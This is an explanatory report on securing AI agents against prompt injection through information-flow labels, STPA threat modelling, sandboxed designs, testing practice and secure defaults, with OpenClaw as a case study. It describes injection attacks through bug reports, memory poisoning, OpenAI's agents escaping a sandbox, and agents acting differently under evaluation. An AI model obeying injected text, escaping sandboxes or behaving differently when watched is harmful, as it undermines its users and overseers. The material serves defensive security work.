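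Meta's Agents Rule of Two, covered in *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), is broader. It allows an agent no more than two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have human supervision or some other reliable check. The rule covers the agent that deletes records, because deleting them counts as a change.

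The main criticism of the rule is that two properties can be enough to cause harm. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits a public safety guide satisfies the rule because it has no private data or sensitive access, but a comment could make it publish dangerous advice. Forbidding that pair of properties too would fix the problem, but it would rule out many useful agents and complicate the rule.

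Both rules restrict an agent based on what it could do, whereas labels track what it has read. An ordinary email assistant has all three properties, so the Rule of Two requires supervision even when the assistant is sending a birthday greeting. A per-session limit can also miss attacks that span several sessions. In the ChatGPT memory attack, a stranger's text entered the app's memory in one conversation and did its damage in later ones. A developer who treats stored memories as trusted would count those later conversations as free of untrustworthy input.

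### Attacks that contain no instructions

Separating plans from data prevents a stranger's text from adding actions, but the data can still be false, like the fraudulent invoice with the wrong account number. Kim and colleagues treat such malicious data, which also includes harmful software packages, as a separate route of attack from prompt injection. In Costa and colleagues' example, the user wants to send a colleague a summary of three emails, and one of the emails can make the quarantined model write an empty summary. FIDES could block any outgoing text that untrusted data has influenced, but then it could never send a summary of emails from strangers.

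CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia also trust the user, the planning model and the tools. They therefore don't guarantee protection against a malicious tool that describes itself as a helper for a popular one, or against the planning model's own mistakes, such as sending the right file to the wrong colleague when both colleagues are allowed to read it.

### Tasks that arrive in the data

An agent can't plan some requests in advance because the user has left the instructions outside the request itself. Costa and colleagues classed a task as data-dependent if the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent finds. Such tasks made up 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks, but 10% or less of the travel and office tasks. In a typical banking task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so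 the policy blocks the payment.

Some designers accept this loss. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. Their patterns prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks in exchange for much better protection from prompt injection. This suits an agent with a few well-defined jobs, but people buy general assistants to handle tasks that weren't specified in advance.

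Endorsement is another option, and better evidence of a document's origin could make it easier to grant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a signature from a known maintainer could justify a less restrictive label for documentation or a code change. But a signature only proves who signed the text, and the maintainer may have been careless or copied a stranger's paragraph into it. The paper therefore calls for a policy to authorise each exception and for checks to continue afterwards.

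### Labels inside a model

Label explosion would be much less of a problem if a program could determine which parts of the context a model had used. When a conventional program copies one variable into another, a monitor can follow the copy. A language model processes all its input together, so for now a monitor can only safely assume that every input has influenced every output.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes three lines of research. The first would use graded labels to estimate how much information an output carries about each source. The second would use causal tests, removing or altering a source and measuring how the model's actions change. The third would study the model's internal workings to build a simpler program that behaves the same way, then track labels through it.

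Developers would also have to decide how finely to label the context. A token is too small to have an obvious origin, while a whole web page may mix the owner's text with comments from strangers. Existing boundaries, such as those between messages or websites, are a practical starting point.

Some systems already track influence more closely. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which follows labels through neural and conventional components, and Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call. Costa and colleagues also discuss a method that finds the messages that most influenced an answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer needs only those messages' labels, because the model's input contained nothing else.

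Regenerating the answer keeps the guarantee but requires extra model calls. Estimating influence loses the guarantee, because a program that drops the labels of sources that seem to have had little effect may drop the label of one that changed a single digit in an account number.

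## Analysing and testing a whole design: a worked example

Permissions, sandboxes and data labels each limit part of what an agent can do. Before release, the developer has to find out whether these controls work together, but can't test every sequence of actions. One approach is to trace data through the system and look for places where an attacker could interfere. Another is to start from unacceptable outcomes and work back to the actions that could cause them.

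### Following the data

Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system and how, preferably before building it. Developers often start with a diagram of the system's programs, data stores and outside parties, with arrows showing the data that passes between them. They add trust boundaries, lines between zones with different privileges. Then they check each part of the diagram against STRIDE, a list of six threats: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

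*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) applies this method to a healthcare system with eight zones. The researchers treated every flow between zones as a possible attack path and assumed that flows within a zone were secure. That assumption is risky for an agent, because its developer's instructions and a stranger's text end up in the same prompt. Microsoft advises developers to treat prompt assembly as its own security boundary.

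*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agents' source code, splits tampering into two threats. An attacker's data can enter through the component that builds the prompt, or through the components that carry out tool calls and load skills, and a check in one place doesn't cover the other. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category to the list of threat categories, for attacks specific to agents, such as prompt injection. Developers are less likely to miss a threat with the longer list, but they still go through the diagram one part at a time.

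In its guidance on AI threat modelling, Microsoft says that failures often occur where components meet, and that developers can't reason about just one path through a system whose behaviour varies. STRIDE also concentrates on attackers, so it can miss failures that involve no attack, such as when the OpenClaw agent shut down its own gateway.

### Starting from the losses

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to apply System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method common in aviation and other high-risk fields. Analysts use it to look for harmful interactions between parts of a system, even when no part has broken.

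Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft coming in to land. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, which sends the computer a false signal that the craft has touched down. The computer then treats the craft as landed and disables the thrusters in mid-air, so the craft crashes. Disabling the thrusters would have been correct if the craft had been on the ground.

Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, divides the method into four steps, which an agent developer could follow like this:

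1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. VTT, a Finnish research organisation, describes a hazard as a state that comes before a loss and that designers can eliminate or control. A sandbox that can reach other customers' code is a hazard, and a leak of that code is a loss.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what can give commands to each part and what feedback comes back.
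3. Find the unsafe control actions. A command can cause harm if someone gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or ends it too early or too late.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen, such as a false belief that came from misleading feedback.

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance recommended such methods for agents, arguing that security risks often come from interactions between models, people, tools and data, so analysing components separately is not enough. They recommend STPA and its security extension, STPA-Sec, for both planned and operating systems, and a related method, CAST, for finding the causes of an incident. They give no worked example and no evidence of how well these methods work on agents.

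In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. They list the people the agent affects and what each of them values, then define a loss for each value. For example, a leak of private information is a loss because the user values privacy, and a late notification is a loss because the other people at a meeting value prompt notice.

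In this example, the user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the nature of the appointment in its email to colleagues. There is no attacker, and the agent needs both its calendar and email tools. A developer who started from the user's privacy would have a reason to examine how the agent could use the two tools together.

### A bug-fixing agent: what could go wrong

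Suppose a company offers an agent that reads public bug reports, runs a project's code and proposes patches, like the GitHub assistant that IBM's testers attacked. The following analysis and design are an illustration built from published principles, and nobody has tested the combination. The developer might start with four losses:

- A harmful change reaches the project's users or other software that depends on it.
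- Private code or credentials reach someone who has no right to them.
- An outsider takes control of the machines that run the agent.
- Genuine bugs go unfixed because the agent is too restricted or unreliable.

Every loss on the list except unfixed bugs corresponds to an attacker's goal in Eykholt and colleagues' threat model. Unfixed bugs are included because an agent that did nothing would avoid all the other losses.

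Data crosses a trust boundary when a stranger's report enters the prompt, and when the project's code and outside packages enter the sandbox. It also crosses one if a program in the sandbox connects to the network. The finished patch crosses one on its way to GitHub and another when a maintainer merges it into the official code.

| Control action | When it would be unsafe | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
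| The agent runs a program | The program can reach credentials or another customer's code | Leak; outside control |
| The agent downloads a package | A stranger's text influenced the choice of package | Harmful change; outside control |
| The agent posts a comment | The comment contains private code and the page is public | Leak |
| The maintainer merges a patch | The agent has changed the patch since the maintainer reviewed it | Harmful change |
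| The company's staff stop a run | They stop it too late or not at all | Any of the four |
| The platform deletes a sandbox | It does so after another task has started using it, or before saving the logs | Leak; slower recovery |

The developer then asks why someone would take each of these actions. A maintainer might start the agent on a malicious report because GitHub's display hides part of the text, as it did in IBM's test. Like the spacecraft's computer, the maintainer would be acting sensibly on false information. The design therefore has to show maintainers the same text that the model receives.

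### Building the design

The first decision is to separate reading from acting. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends distinct roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. In this design, a reader model with no tools turns the bug report into a form that lists the affected version, the file names, the error message and the steps to reproduce the bug. A worker agent uses the form to find the bug and write a patch. A publisher, a short program with no model in it, posts the result and is the only part that can write to GitHub.

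Ordinary code can check some fields of the form, for example by confirming that the named files exist. But the steps to reproduce a bug are free text, and an attacker can put instructions there. The developer should therefore design everything else as if an attacker controlled the worker.

The worker gets a copy of one project and no GitHub credential. The publisher gets a short-lived credential that lets it post one comment on this bug report and open one pull request, but not merge. Even this narrow permission can expose other credentials, because opening a pull request often starts a project's automated tests, and the service that runs them may have credentials of its own. These tests should run without secrets until a maintainer has reviewed the patch.

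The platform creates a new lightweight virtual machine for each bug report and destroys it after the run. The machine contains one project and shares no storage with other runs. The program that calls the model runs outside the virtual machine and sends commands into it.

The platform installs the project's usual packages before the worker starts, then blocks all network connections from the machine. Keeping a package service available during the run would be more convenient, but OpenAI's agents escaped through such a service.

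Labelling every sentence would be impractical, so the platform gives each run a single label. Every run processes a stranger's text, so its output is untrusted and can only become a proposal. The label also restricts the output to people who may read the project's code. If the code is private but the bug report is public, the publisher posts only a fixed notice on the report and puts the explanation in the pull request, which only project members can open.

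A maintainer decides whether to merge. The review page shows the raw text of the bug report and highlights changes to packages and build files. The platform tests the patch on a fresh copy of the project in another disposable machine, because the worker may have altered its own copy. Approval covers one exact version of the patch, and any later change cancels the approval. The agent does not decide whether approval is necessary, which is also what the Australian Signals Directorate advises.

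### Linking actions to their inputs

The platform also needs logs that connect each action to the inputs the model had seen. It assigns an identifier to every comment, file and tool result that enters a prompt. It then logs each tool call with its result, the identifiers of everything in the model's context, and the versions of the model, prompt and policy. Someone who finds a strange line in a patch can use these logs to list the inputs that could have influenced it.

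*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar "evidence ledger" for agents that do security work. The ledger would record where each claim came from, which tool or model produced it, and whether anyone had validated it.

An investigator can't tell from such a log which sentence caused an action. They could rerun the task without one of the inputs, but the result would be suggestive at best, because an agent's behaviour can vary between identical runs.

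Eykholt and colleagues point out that a commercial agent's work can span several machines and services, so each request has to include the identifiers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which applies STPA to AI tools for safety analysis, identifies related hazards, such as a model call that is missing from the log. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them. It also warns that an agent's logs can be so long and repetitive that important signals are hard to find.

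### What the design stops and what remains

| Control | What it stops | What it costs the developer | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reader, worker and publisher | Models that read strangers' text can't use a GitHub credential | Three components and a form to maintain | Free text in the form can mislead the worker |
| Task-scoped repository access | Changes to other projects or to the official code | A new credential for every run | Harmful content in the permitted comment or pull request |
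| Disposable sandbox | Direct access to the host and leftovers from other runs | Start-up time and machine images to keep up to date | Flaws in the virtual machine software |
| No network during the run | Remote control and direct theft of data | Preparing packages in advance; some bugs need a live service | A malicious package among those already installed |
| One label per run | Private code in public comments; automatic merging | Keeping labels correct for every project and page | Wrong labels; false statements in permitted places |
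| Human merge decision | Unreviewed changes to the official code | A review page, and the maintainers' time | Well-hidden vulnerabilities and inattentive reviewers |
| Linked logs | Nothing directly, but they help people detect and repair harm | Storage, and protection for any secrets in the logs | Harm that happens before anyone looks |

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a bug report, as the IBM testers did. The worker may obey them and try to connect to an outside machine, but the sandbox has no route there. The worker may also alter its copy of the code, but the platform tests the patch on a fresh copy. The attacker's best remaining option is probably a patch that passes the tests, looks reasonable and contains a vulnerability.

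Much of the remaining risk therefore lies in the maintainers' decision to merge a patch. Maintainers may check patches to their own code more carefully than Anthropic's testers checked commands, but the developer shouldn't rely on that. The publisher could also refuse any patch that changes packages, build files or login code, though this would leave more genuine bugs unfixed.

### Checking the policy with logic

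A developer can check some properties of such a design without running it. Doshi and colleagues wrote precise rules for their calendar agent. After changing an event, the agent must email everyone attending, and no email may contain details that should be kept private from its recipient.

They described the agent's tools, messages and labels in Alloy, a modelling language based on logic. Alloy's analyser searches every possible sequence of steps up to a chosen length for one that breaks a rule. Without a policy, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data in an email. With the policy, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. Checking that the agent can still do useful work matters because a policy that blocked every action would also prevent leaks.

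Rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention that a cautious developer could block all email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. If the agent has to list the events to find a clash, it could then never send the required notifications. A formal check can reveal such a conflict before release.

For the bug-fixing agent, a useful question would be whether any sequence of actions ends with a merged patch that no maintainer approved. If approval applied to the whole pull request, the analyser should find one in which the maintainer approves the patch, the agent changes it, and the maintainer merges the changed version. Tying approval to an exact version removes this sequence.

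This kind of check has several limits. If the search stops at ten steps, it will miss a leak that takes twelve. The check examines a description of the system, so the real code may behave differently. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the component that would enforce their rules on a running agent. Their approach also relies on declarations of what each tool can do, how sensitive its data is and how far to trust it. They consider such declarations fairly reliable for a company's own tools, but think tools from an open market need some further guarantee.

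Eykholt and colleagues found that OpenClaw's permission rules apply at several levels, with complicated rules about which takes priority. An audit can miss a mistake in such a policy because every setting can be valid even when the policy isn't what the user wanted. Eykholt and colleagues also list formal verification among OpenClaw's defences, but its repository was no longer available, so they couldn't determine the details. Outsiders can't judge what that verification is worth without knowing which properties the developers proved and under which assumptions.

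### Attacking the finished agent

Red-teaming means having people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. It tests the real agent, including parts that a formal description leaves out. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is weaker evidence of safety because the attackers may have lacked the skill, time or access to succeed.

Red-teaming can also correct a threat model. Microsoft's April 2025 list of failure modes in agentic AI relied largely on interviews, threat modelling and early experience. The company's red team revised it in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), after a year of attacking agents.

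The Australian Signals Directorate warns that current evaluations only partly reproduce real conditions and that small changes in wording can alter their results. Agents may also behave differently when they are being evaluated, so good results may not carry over to ordinary use.

Some tests avoid this problem because they don't need a model. The bug-fixing design assumes that an attacker controls the worker, so a tester can replace the model with a script that attempts forbidden actions, such as opening a network connection or reading another project. These tests are much easier to reproduce than tests with a model, and the developer can run them after every code change.

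Dai and colleagues recommend giving each high-risk route a test that fails when someone removes the control. For example, if a network test still passes with the network block switched off, it isn't testing the block. They also recommend organising controls around what needs protection, so that the same rule covers a secret whether the agent reaches it through a shell, a browser or a plug-in.

### How developers and researchers test now

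Dai and colleagues also looked at testing in their September 2026 study of 157 open-source agent projects. Reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests as they stood in May, and recorded only practices they could trace to a file. They found conventional software tests in 137 projects (87.3%), security or safety tests in 95 (60.5%), and benchmarks or similar evaluations in 78 (49.7%). Only eight projects (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks.

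Some projects test their boundaries carefully. Browser Use, an agent that operates websites, has tests to confirm that it blocks forbidden sites and removes password fields from the page content it collects. These tests can catch a broken control, but they don't show whether hostile text can cause the model to misuse the sites it is allowed to visit.

The researchers didn't run the tests. They used language models to help find relevant files and checked the results by hand, but didn't measure how often reviewers agreed. Companies may also keep their attack tests private. Even if the true number of projects with prompt-injection tests were five times higher than they found, about three quarters would still have none.

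The August 2026 survey by Nie and colleagues covers agents that do security work, such as finding vulnerabilities or breaking into test systems. It shows whether researchers check that powerful agents stay within their limits, though it isn't about how to secure agents. Nie and colleagues first found 108 papers, of which 48 were suitable. They expanded the pool to 144 by following citations to and from those 48, then selected 100 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to March 2026.

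| What the papers measured | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent completed its task | 51% |
| Consistency, such as across repeated runs | 18% |
| Resistance to prompt injection | 6% |
| Whether the agent stayed within its authorised scope | 5% |
| Accuracy of tool calls | 1% |

Seventy papers didn't assess whether the agent stayed within bounds or was reliable under attack. In 95 papers, the agent could work fully autonomously, but only 13 described a layer of guardrails or policy enforcement.

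Nie and colleagues counted only what each paper explicitly described and excluded preprints and company reports, so they may have missed some recent or commercial practice. Many of the agents also ran in closed test environments, where they may have seemed unlikely to leave their authorised scope. After the escapes of summer 2026, a closed environment is a poor reason not to measure whether agents stay in scope. In both studies, tests of whether agents worked were far more common than tests of whether they resisted hostile text. Neither study measured how many agents would fail the second kind of test.

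### Testing again after a model update

Anthropic found in adaptive tests that a newer model can be easier to attack than an older one. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends evaluating agents throughout development and when their models, tools or access change. It also recommends keeping earlier versions so that developers can return to one that worked.

The bug-fixing agent's scripted boundary tests would give the same results after a model update, because they don't use the model. The developer would have to repeat the tests that measure how accurately the reader fills in the form, how often hidden text misleads the worker, and how many genuine bugs the agent fixes. The developer would also have to retest whether maintainers' reviews catch harmful patches, since a better model may write ones that are harder to spot.

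A more capable model may also find a way out of a sandbox that held its predecessor, and a script could miss that route because it tries only those its author thought of. The developer should therefore have the new model attack the sandbox in isolation before using the model on customers' projects. If a model provider updates a hosted model without changing its name, the developer may not know that any of this is necessary, so it's safer to request a fixed version where the provider offers one.

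## Secure by design: safe defaults and who carries the burden

The bug-fixing agent's design calls for disposable virtual machines, short-lived credentials, labels and linked logs. Few small teams could build and maintain all of this, and every team with an agent would have to repeat much of the same work. Secure by design is the idea that makers should build protection into a product's architecture so that users don't have to add their own.

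Two related terms are narrower than "secure by design". A product is secure by default if it is safe before anyone changes a setting. A secure development process includes threat modelling, code review and testing before release.

A product can have any one of these without the others. IBM's two targets had gone through formal review but were poorly isolated, which is a design flaw. Claude Code has a sandbox that the operating system enforces, but Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes it as something the user turns on. An agent that ships with all its tools disabled is secure by default, but it may become dangerous as soon as the user enables one.

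### The campaign to move the work to makers

In April 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from other countries published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which argues for moving this work from customers to software makers. The paper, revised that October, asks makers to take responsibility for their customers' security, be open about flaws and put senior executives in charge of the effort. When a maker fixes a flaw, its customers don't each have to work around it, which many wouldn't know how to do.

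Makers often publish "hardening guides", which list the settings a careful customer should tighten. CISA wanted makers to tighten those settings before release and publish "loosening guides" instead, which would explain the risk of relaxing each one. The kind of guide a product needs is therefore a useful test of its defaults.

The campaign relied on persuasion. In May 2024, 68 companies signed a voluntary pledge to work towards seven goals, such as reducing default passwords. The two officials who had led the campaign left CISA in April 2025. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew a rule that had required federal agencies to collect standard statements from suppliers about their development practices, though agencies may still ask for them.

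Although the campaign has lost momentum, the May 2026 guidance on agents, which CISA wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate and other Five Eyes agencies, still includes Secure by Design among the proven principles that organisations should apply to AI. But the emphasis has moved towards customers. CISA's (2026) notice announcing the guidance lists four groups of recommendations, such as limiting agents' access and monitoring them continuously, and an organisation that merely adopts an agent could be expected to follow all of them.

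### What each party can see and change

Cloud companies have long published shared-responsibility models, which divide security work between provider and customer. Amazon, for example, secures its buildings, hardware and virtualisation software, and customers secure their own data, accounts and programs. The provider's share grows if it also runs the operating system or the application.

This two-party division fits agents badly. An agent developer who rents a virtual machine from Amazon is its customer, but also a provider to the deployers who buy the agent. Eykholt and colleagues add that AI developers often leave security to the model, by giving it ambiguous prompts, or to users who can't fully assess the risks. A model can't accept this responsibility, and users may not know they have been given it.

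The work could fall mainly on any of four parties, each with a different view of the system.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | The agent's code, prompts, tools and test results | Tools, permissions, checks and logs | Each customer's data and accounts; control over the model's training |
| Model developer | The model's training and its behaviour in many tests | Training, classifiers and model versions | The agent's tools, and the systems they reach |
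| Platform or framework provider | The environment or shared code that many agents use | Sandboxes, credential handling and default settings | The purpose of each task |
| Deployer | Its own data, network and staff roles | Accounts, firewalls, approvals and monitoring | The model's internals, and often the agent's source code |

The Frontier Model Forum assigns deployers most of the enforceable controls, including sandboxing, least privilege, monitoring and, where appropriate, audit logs. It asks model makers to keep working on defences against prompt injection and poisoned memories, anticipate how people will use their models and help others build safeguards. It also gives a role to outside services, such as online shops, which may be able to detect how much authority an agent has.

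This division makes sense for a company that runs an agent on its own servers. A deployer that buys a closed, hosted agent usually can't sandbox the agent's tools, so the provider has to do it. The Forum recognises the general problem and recommends tailoring security advice to the layers each party controls.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners address their advice on design mainly to agentic AI developers, their advice on development to developers and vendors, and their advice on deployment and operation to vendors and operators. They also suggest that developers read the advice for later stages to make sure their products can support it. For example, an operator can't require approval before a deletion if the agent can't pause.

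The documents use "developer" in different senses. The Frontier Model Forum's list of roles makes developers responsible for the underlying models, but elsewhere the term includes whoever builds the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell developers to give each agent its own identity, which is an agent developer's job, and to train models in simulated environments, which many agent developers can't do. A small company that builds an agent on someone else's model could find duties in either document that it lacks the means to carry out.

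The Five Eyes advice on secure defaults has a similar problem. It tells organisations to configure agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, but that instruction appears in the part meant mainly for vendors and operators. A product isn't secure by default if operators have to choose that setting themselves.

A better rule would assign each control to the party that can enforce it for the most agents and has the information to set it correctly. A platform can isolate every agent's programs without knowing what they are for. Only the deployer knows which outside companies should receive its invoices. The permissions for a single task depend on the user's request, so the agent developer has to build a way to derive them from it.

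### Ready-made parts

Eykholt and colleagues want researchers to give developers "plug-and-play" security tools rather than just tell them to build securely. Their example is a hardened sandbox that a developer could add through a simple programming interface, without expertise in prompt injection or agent security. They argue that agents' attack surfaces have already outgrown the expertise of typical developers and users. They propose such tools as a direction for research and don't test them.

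Studies of other ready-made security components partly support this approach. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017), 256 Python programmers each attempted common encryption tasks with one of five libraries. Simpler libraries prevented some mistakes because they offered fewer insecure options. But programmers still struggled when a simple library had poor documentation, lacked examples or gave no help with storing keys. In about 20% of the tasks where the code worked, the programmer wrongly believed it was secure.

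In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017) asked 20 computer science students to build the login part of a website. Ten of them received instructions that didn't mention security, and none of those ten stored the passwords securely, even though some were using a framework with built-in support for secure storage. The sample is tiny and the students weren't professionals, but the study illustrates why it matters whether protections are on by default.

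Neither study involved agents. If their results apply to agents, a sandbox that developers have to find and switch on will help much less than one that runs by default. The sandbox would also need to come with supporting features, such as a safe way to supply credentials, because developers would otherwise improvise their own.

Ready-made sandboxes for agents exist. Docker's *Default security posture* describes one that contains no credentials unless the user supplies them. By default, however, the agent works directly in the user's project folder and can change its build scripts and Git hooks, which are programs that run automatically when someone uses Git. If the user later runs a changed script or triggers a changed hook outside the sandbox, the agent's code runs with the user's permissions. Docker therefore recommends reviewing certain files after a session. A developer who adds the sandbox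 without knowing this leaves the agent's code a way to run outside it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to include only components that the owner "fully understands" and whose risks the owner accepts. Taken literally, this conflicts with IBM's proposal, since ready-made parts are meant to be used without developers having to understand them. As a workable compromise, developers could learn what a part doesn't cover, even if they don't know how it works inside. The maker could help by supplying tests that attempt forbidden actions, for developers to run on their own agents.

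### OpenClaw's defaults

OpenClaw, an AI agent, shows how much defaults matter when many people use the software. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. By 26 August 2026, it had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks, which are copies that other people can develop separately, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. A central program called the gateway connects the agent to messaging apps, so its owner can give it tasks from a phone.

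In February 2026, Eykholt and colleagues found defences spread across the whole program. New devices and unknown senders needed pairing, lists of permitted users controlled group chats, the agent's tools could run in containers, and a malware service scanned skills.

But the overlapping permission lists were easy to get wrong, and the unsandboxed main session usually had all the owner's privileges. In theory, hostile text could therefore lead the agent to change OpenClaw's settings or code and switch off its protections one by one. Eykholt and colleagues think this risk comes from letting an agent act as its user, and that patching a particular bug wouldn't remove it.

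OpenClaw's sandbox was still off by default in autumn 2026. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* and *Security*, from September and October 2026, describe most of the current defaults, and *Configuration — agent sandboxing* gives the sandbox settings in full.

| Part of OpenClaw | Default in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | Only from the same machine, except in container images |
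| Private message from a stranger | Most chat channels send a pairing code and don't process the message |
| Group chats | Only permitted groups, usually when someone mentions the agent |
| Shell commands | Run on the host machine without approval |
| Sandbox | Off |
| Sandbox, once somebody turns it on | No network, read-only system files, an account without administrator rights |

These defaults restrict who can talk to the agent but put few limits on what it can do, because the project assumes that OpenClaw is a personal assistant with one trusted operator for each gateway. According to its documentation, people who don't trust each other should use separate gateways and credentials. The OpenClaw security audit treats unrestricted commands as the "chosen default" for a trusted personal assistant.

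A default that depends on trusting the user works well against strangers who send messages, but not against indirect prompt injection, because a trusted owner can still ask the agent to read a hostile web page. It protects the owner only if everything the agent reads is trustworthy too.

OpenClaw is not yet secure by default under CISA's test, because its documentation gives users "hardened baselines" to copy, which serve as a hardening guide. Under the July version of the instructions, people who installed OpenClaw through the package manager npm also had to build the default container image themselves to turn on the sandbox, and the sandbox then had no network access for installing extra software.

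OpenClaw does better on some details. If someone specifically requests the sandbox and none is available, the command fails, whereas Claude Code by default runs the command without one. OpenClaw also has an audit command that warns users who have changed the sandbox's settings but left the sandbox off.

In a post on how OpenClaw became safer, its founder argues that nothing that can run tools, hold credentials and install plugins is "safe by default". Some defaults still leave much less exposed than others. OpenClaw could start with the sandbox on and let the owner grant access to folders and network addresses as tasks require. But the assistant could then do little at first, and many new users presumably installed it for its wide range of abilities.

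### Why defaults may not be enough

Users can turn off safe defaults. Deng and colleagues found that OpenClaw's users could disable both the sandbox and plugin signature checks, and a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions began with permission checks off. But a default still protects everyone who leaves it on, and developers can also set a few limits that users can't turn off. OpenClaw's sandbox, for instance, never exposes the credential and system folders on a fixed list. Such limits have to be rare and well chosen, because a user who needs to get past one may stop using the sandbox.

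A flaw in a shared component, such as a sandbox, can also expose every agent that relies on it. Microsoft's Autopilot, for example, is built on OpenClaw. The same can happen on a single machine, where Docker lets several sandboxes share a store of skills. Sandboxes can only read the store by default, but if a user lets one write to it, that sandbox can change the skills the others load.

One repair or audit of a shared component can also help every project that uses it. The security firm Trail of Bits has audited OpenClaw, and few of the projects built on it could have paid for an audit themselves. IBM's two targets had similar flaws, so separate sandboxes wouldn't necessarily fail independently either.

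The strength of this argument depends on how quickly repairs spread and how fast the component changes. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, reports 106 releases in the project's first 230 days, or about one every two days. The next release, in August, combined over 16,000 proposed changes from 933 contributors. Anyone who maintains a separate copy has to bring in the repairs but can't review everything that comes with them. A small sandbox that changes rarely would be a much better component to share than a whole agent.

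Platform providers can't supply every control because they don't know what task each agent will be given. A sandbox can allow email to a supplier, for example, but it can't determine whether today's invoice should go there. Providers can still supply the mechanism for narrow, temporary permissions and let the agent developer or the user specify them. The Frontier Model Forum sees promise in permissions that expire after one task but considers the approach unsettled, partly because it suits recurring jobs badly. An agent that updates a calendar from new emails every morning would have to request the same access every day.

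Finally, when security work is shared, each party can assume that another has done it. This happened with the agent-building platform that IBM tested, whose makers left the safeguards to users. It helps to write down who is responsible for what, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies. But this is only useful if each party can change the things it is responsible for. A contract that made users responsible for that platform's containers would not have protected anyone, because users could not change them.

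### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes furthest in making secure defaults a legal duty. It entered into force in December 2024, and its requirements apply in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any actively exploited vulnerability in their products, with a first warning within 24 hours.

Under the 2024 text, the Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess their products' risks, take care when choosing third-party components, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. They will also have to ship products in a "secure by default configuration" and without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Before December 2027, the Act doesn't require anyone to ship an agent with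 its sandbox on, and afterwards the right default will depend on the manufacturer's risk assessment and on technical standards.

The Act has no special category for agents, but it covers products with digital elements, including software that connects to a device or network. A coding agent that people install on their computers would normally count if its maker supplies it commercially. The maker's cloud service counts as part of the product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. An agent that exists only as a website generally falls outside the Act, as does one that a company builds for its own staff. IBM's GitHub assistant would be hard to classify, because customers installed a small GitHub application but nearly all the work happened on the provider's servers.

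Every maker of an agent that reads strangers' text knows that someone could hijack it through prompt injection, and nobody can fully fix this in the model. The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities depends on the product's risk assessment, so it will probably require makers to show that a hijacked agent can't do much harm. That would favour sandboxes and narrow permissions over claims about how well a model resists attacks. A stricter reading of the ban, though less plausible, might keep such agents off the market.

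Volunteers who publish free software outside any commercial activity have no duties under the Act. Organisations that support open-source projects meant for commercial use have lighter duties and can't be fined. The OpenClaw Foundation may be one of these organisations. A company that sells an installable product based on OpenClaw would be the product's manufacturer and fully responsible for the defaults it ships, whatever the original project chose.

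EU countries also have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. People harmed by a defective product that goes on sale after that date will be able to claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent. The directive covers harm to individuals, such as injury or the destruction of personal files, so a company whose private code leaked would still depend mainly on its contract.

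The United States has no general equivalent of either law, and the Five Eyes guidance is only advice. Outside the EU, an organisation that wants safe defaults may have to ask for them when it buys an agent, which CISA calls "secure by demand". A large bank can insist on them, but someone who downloads a free assistant has to accept its default settings or learn to change them.
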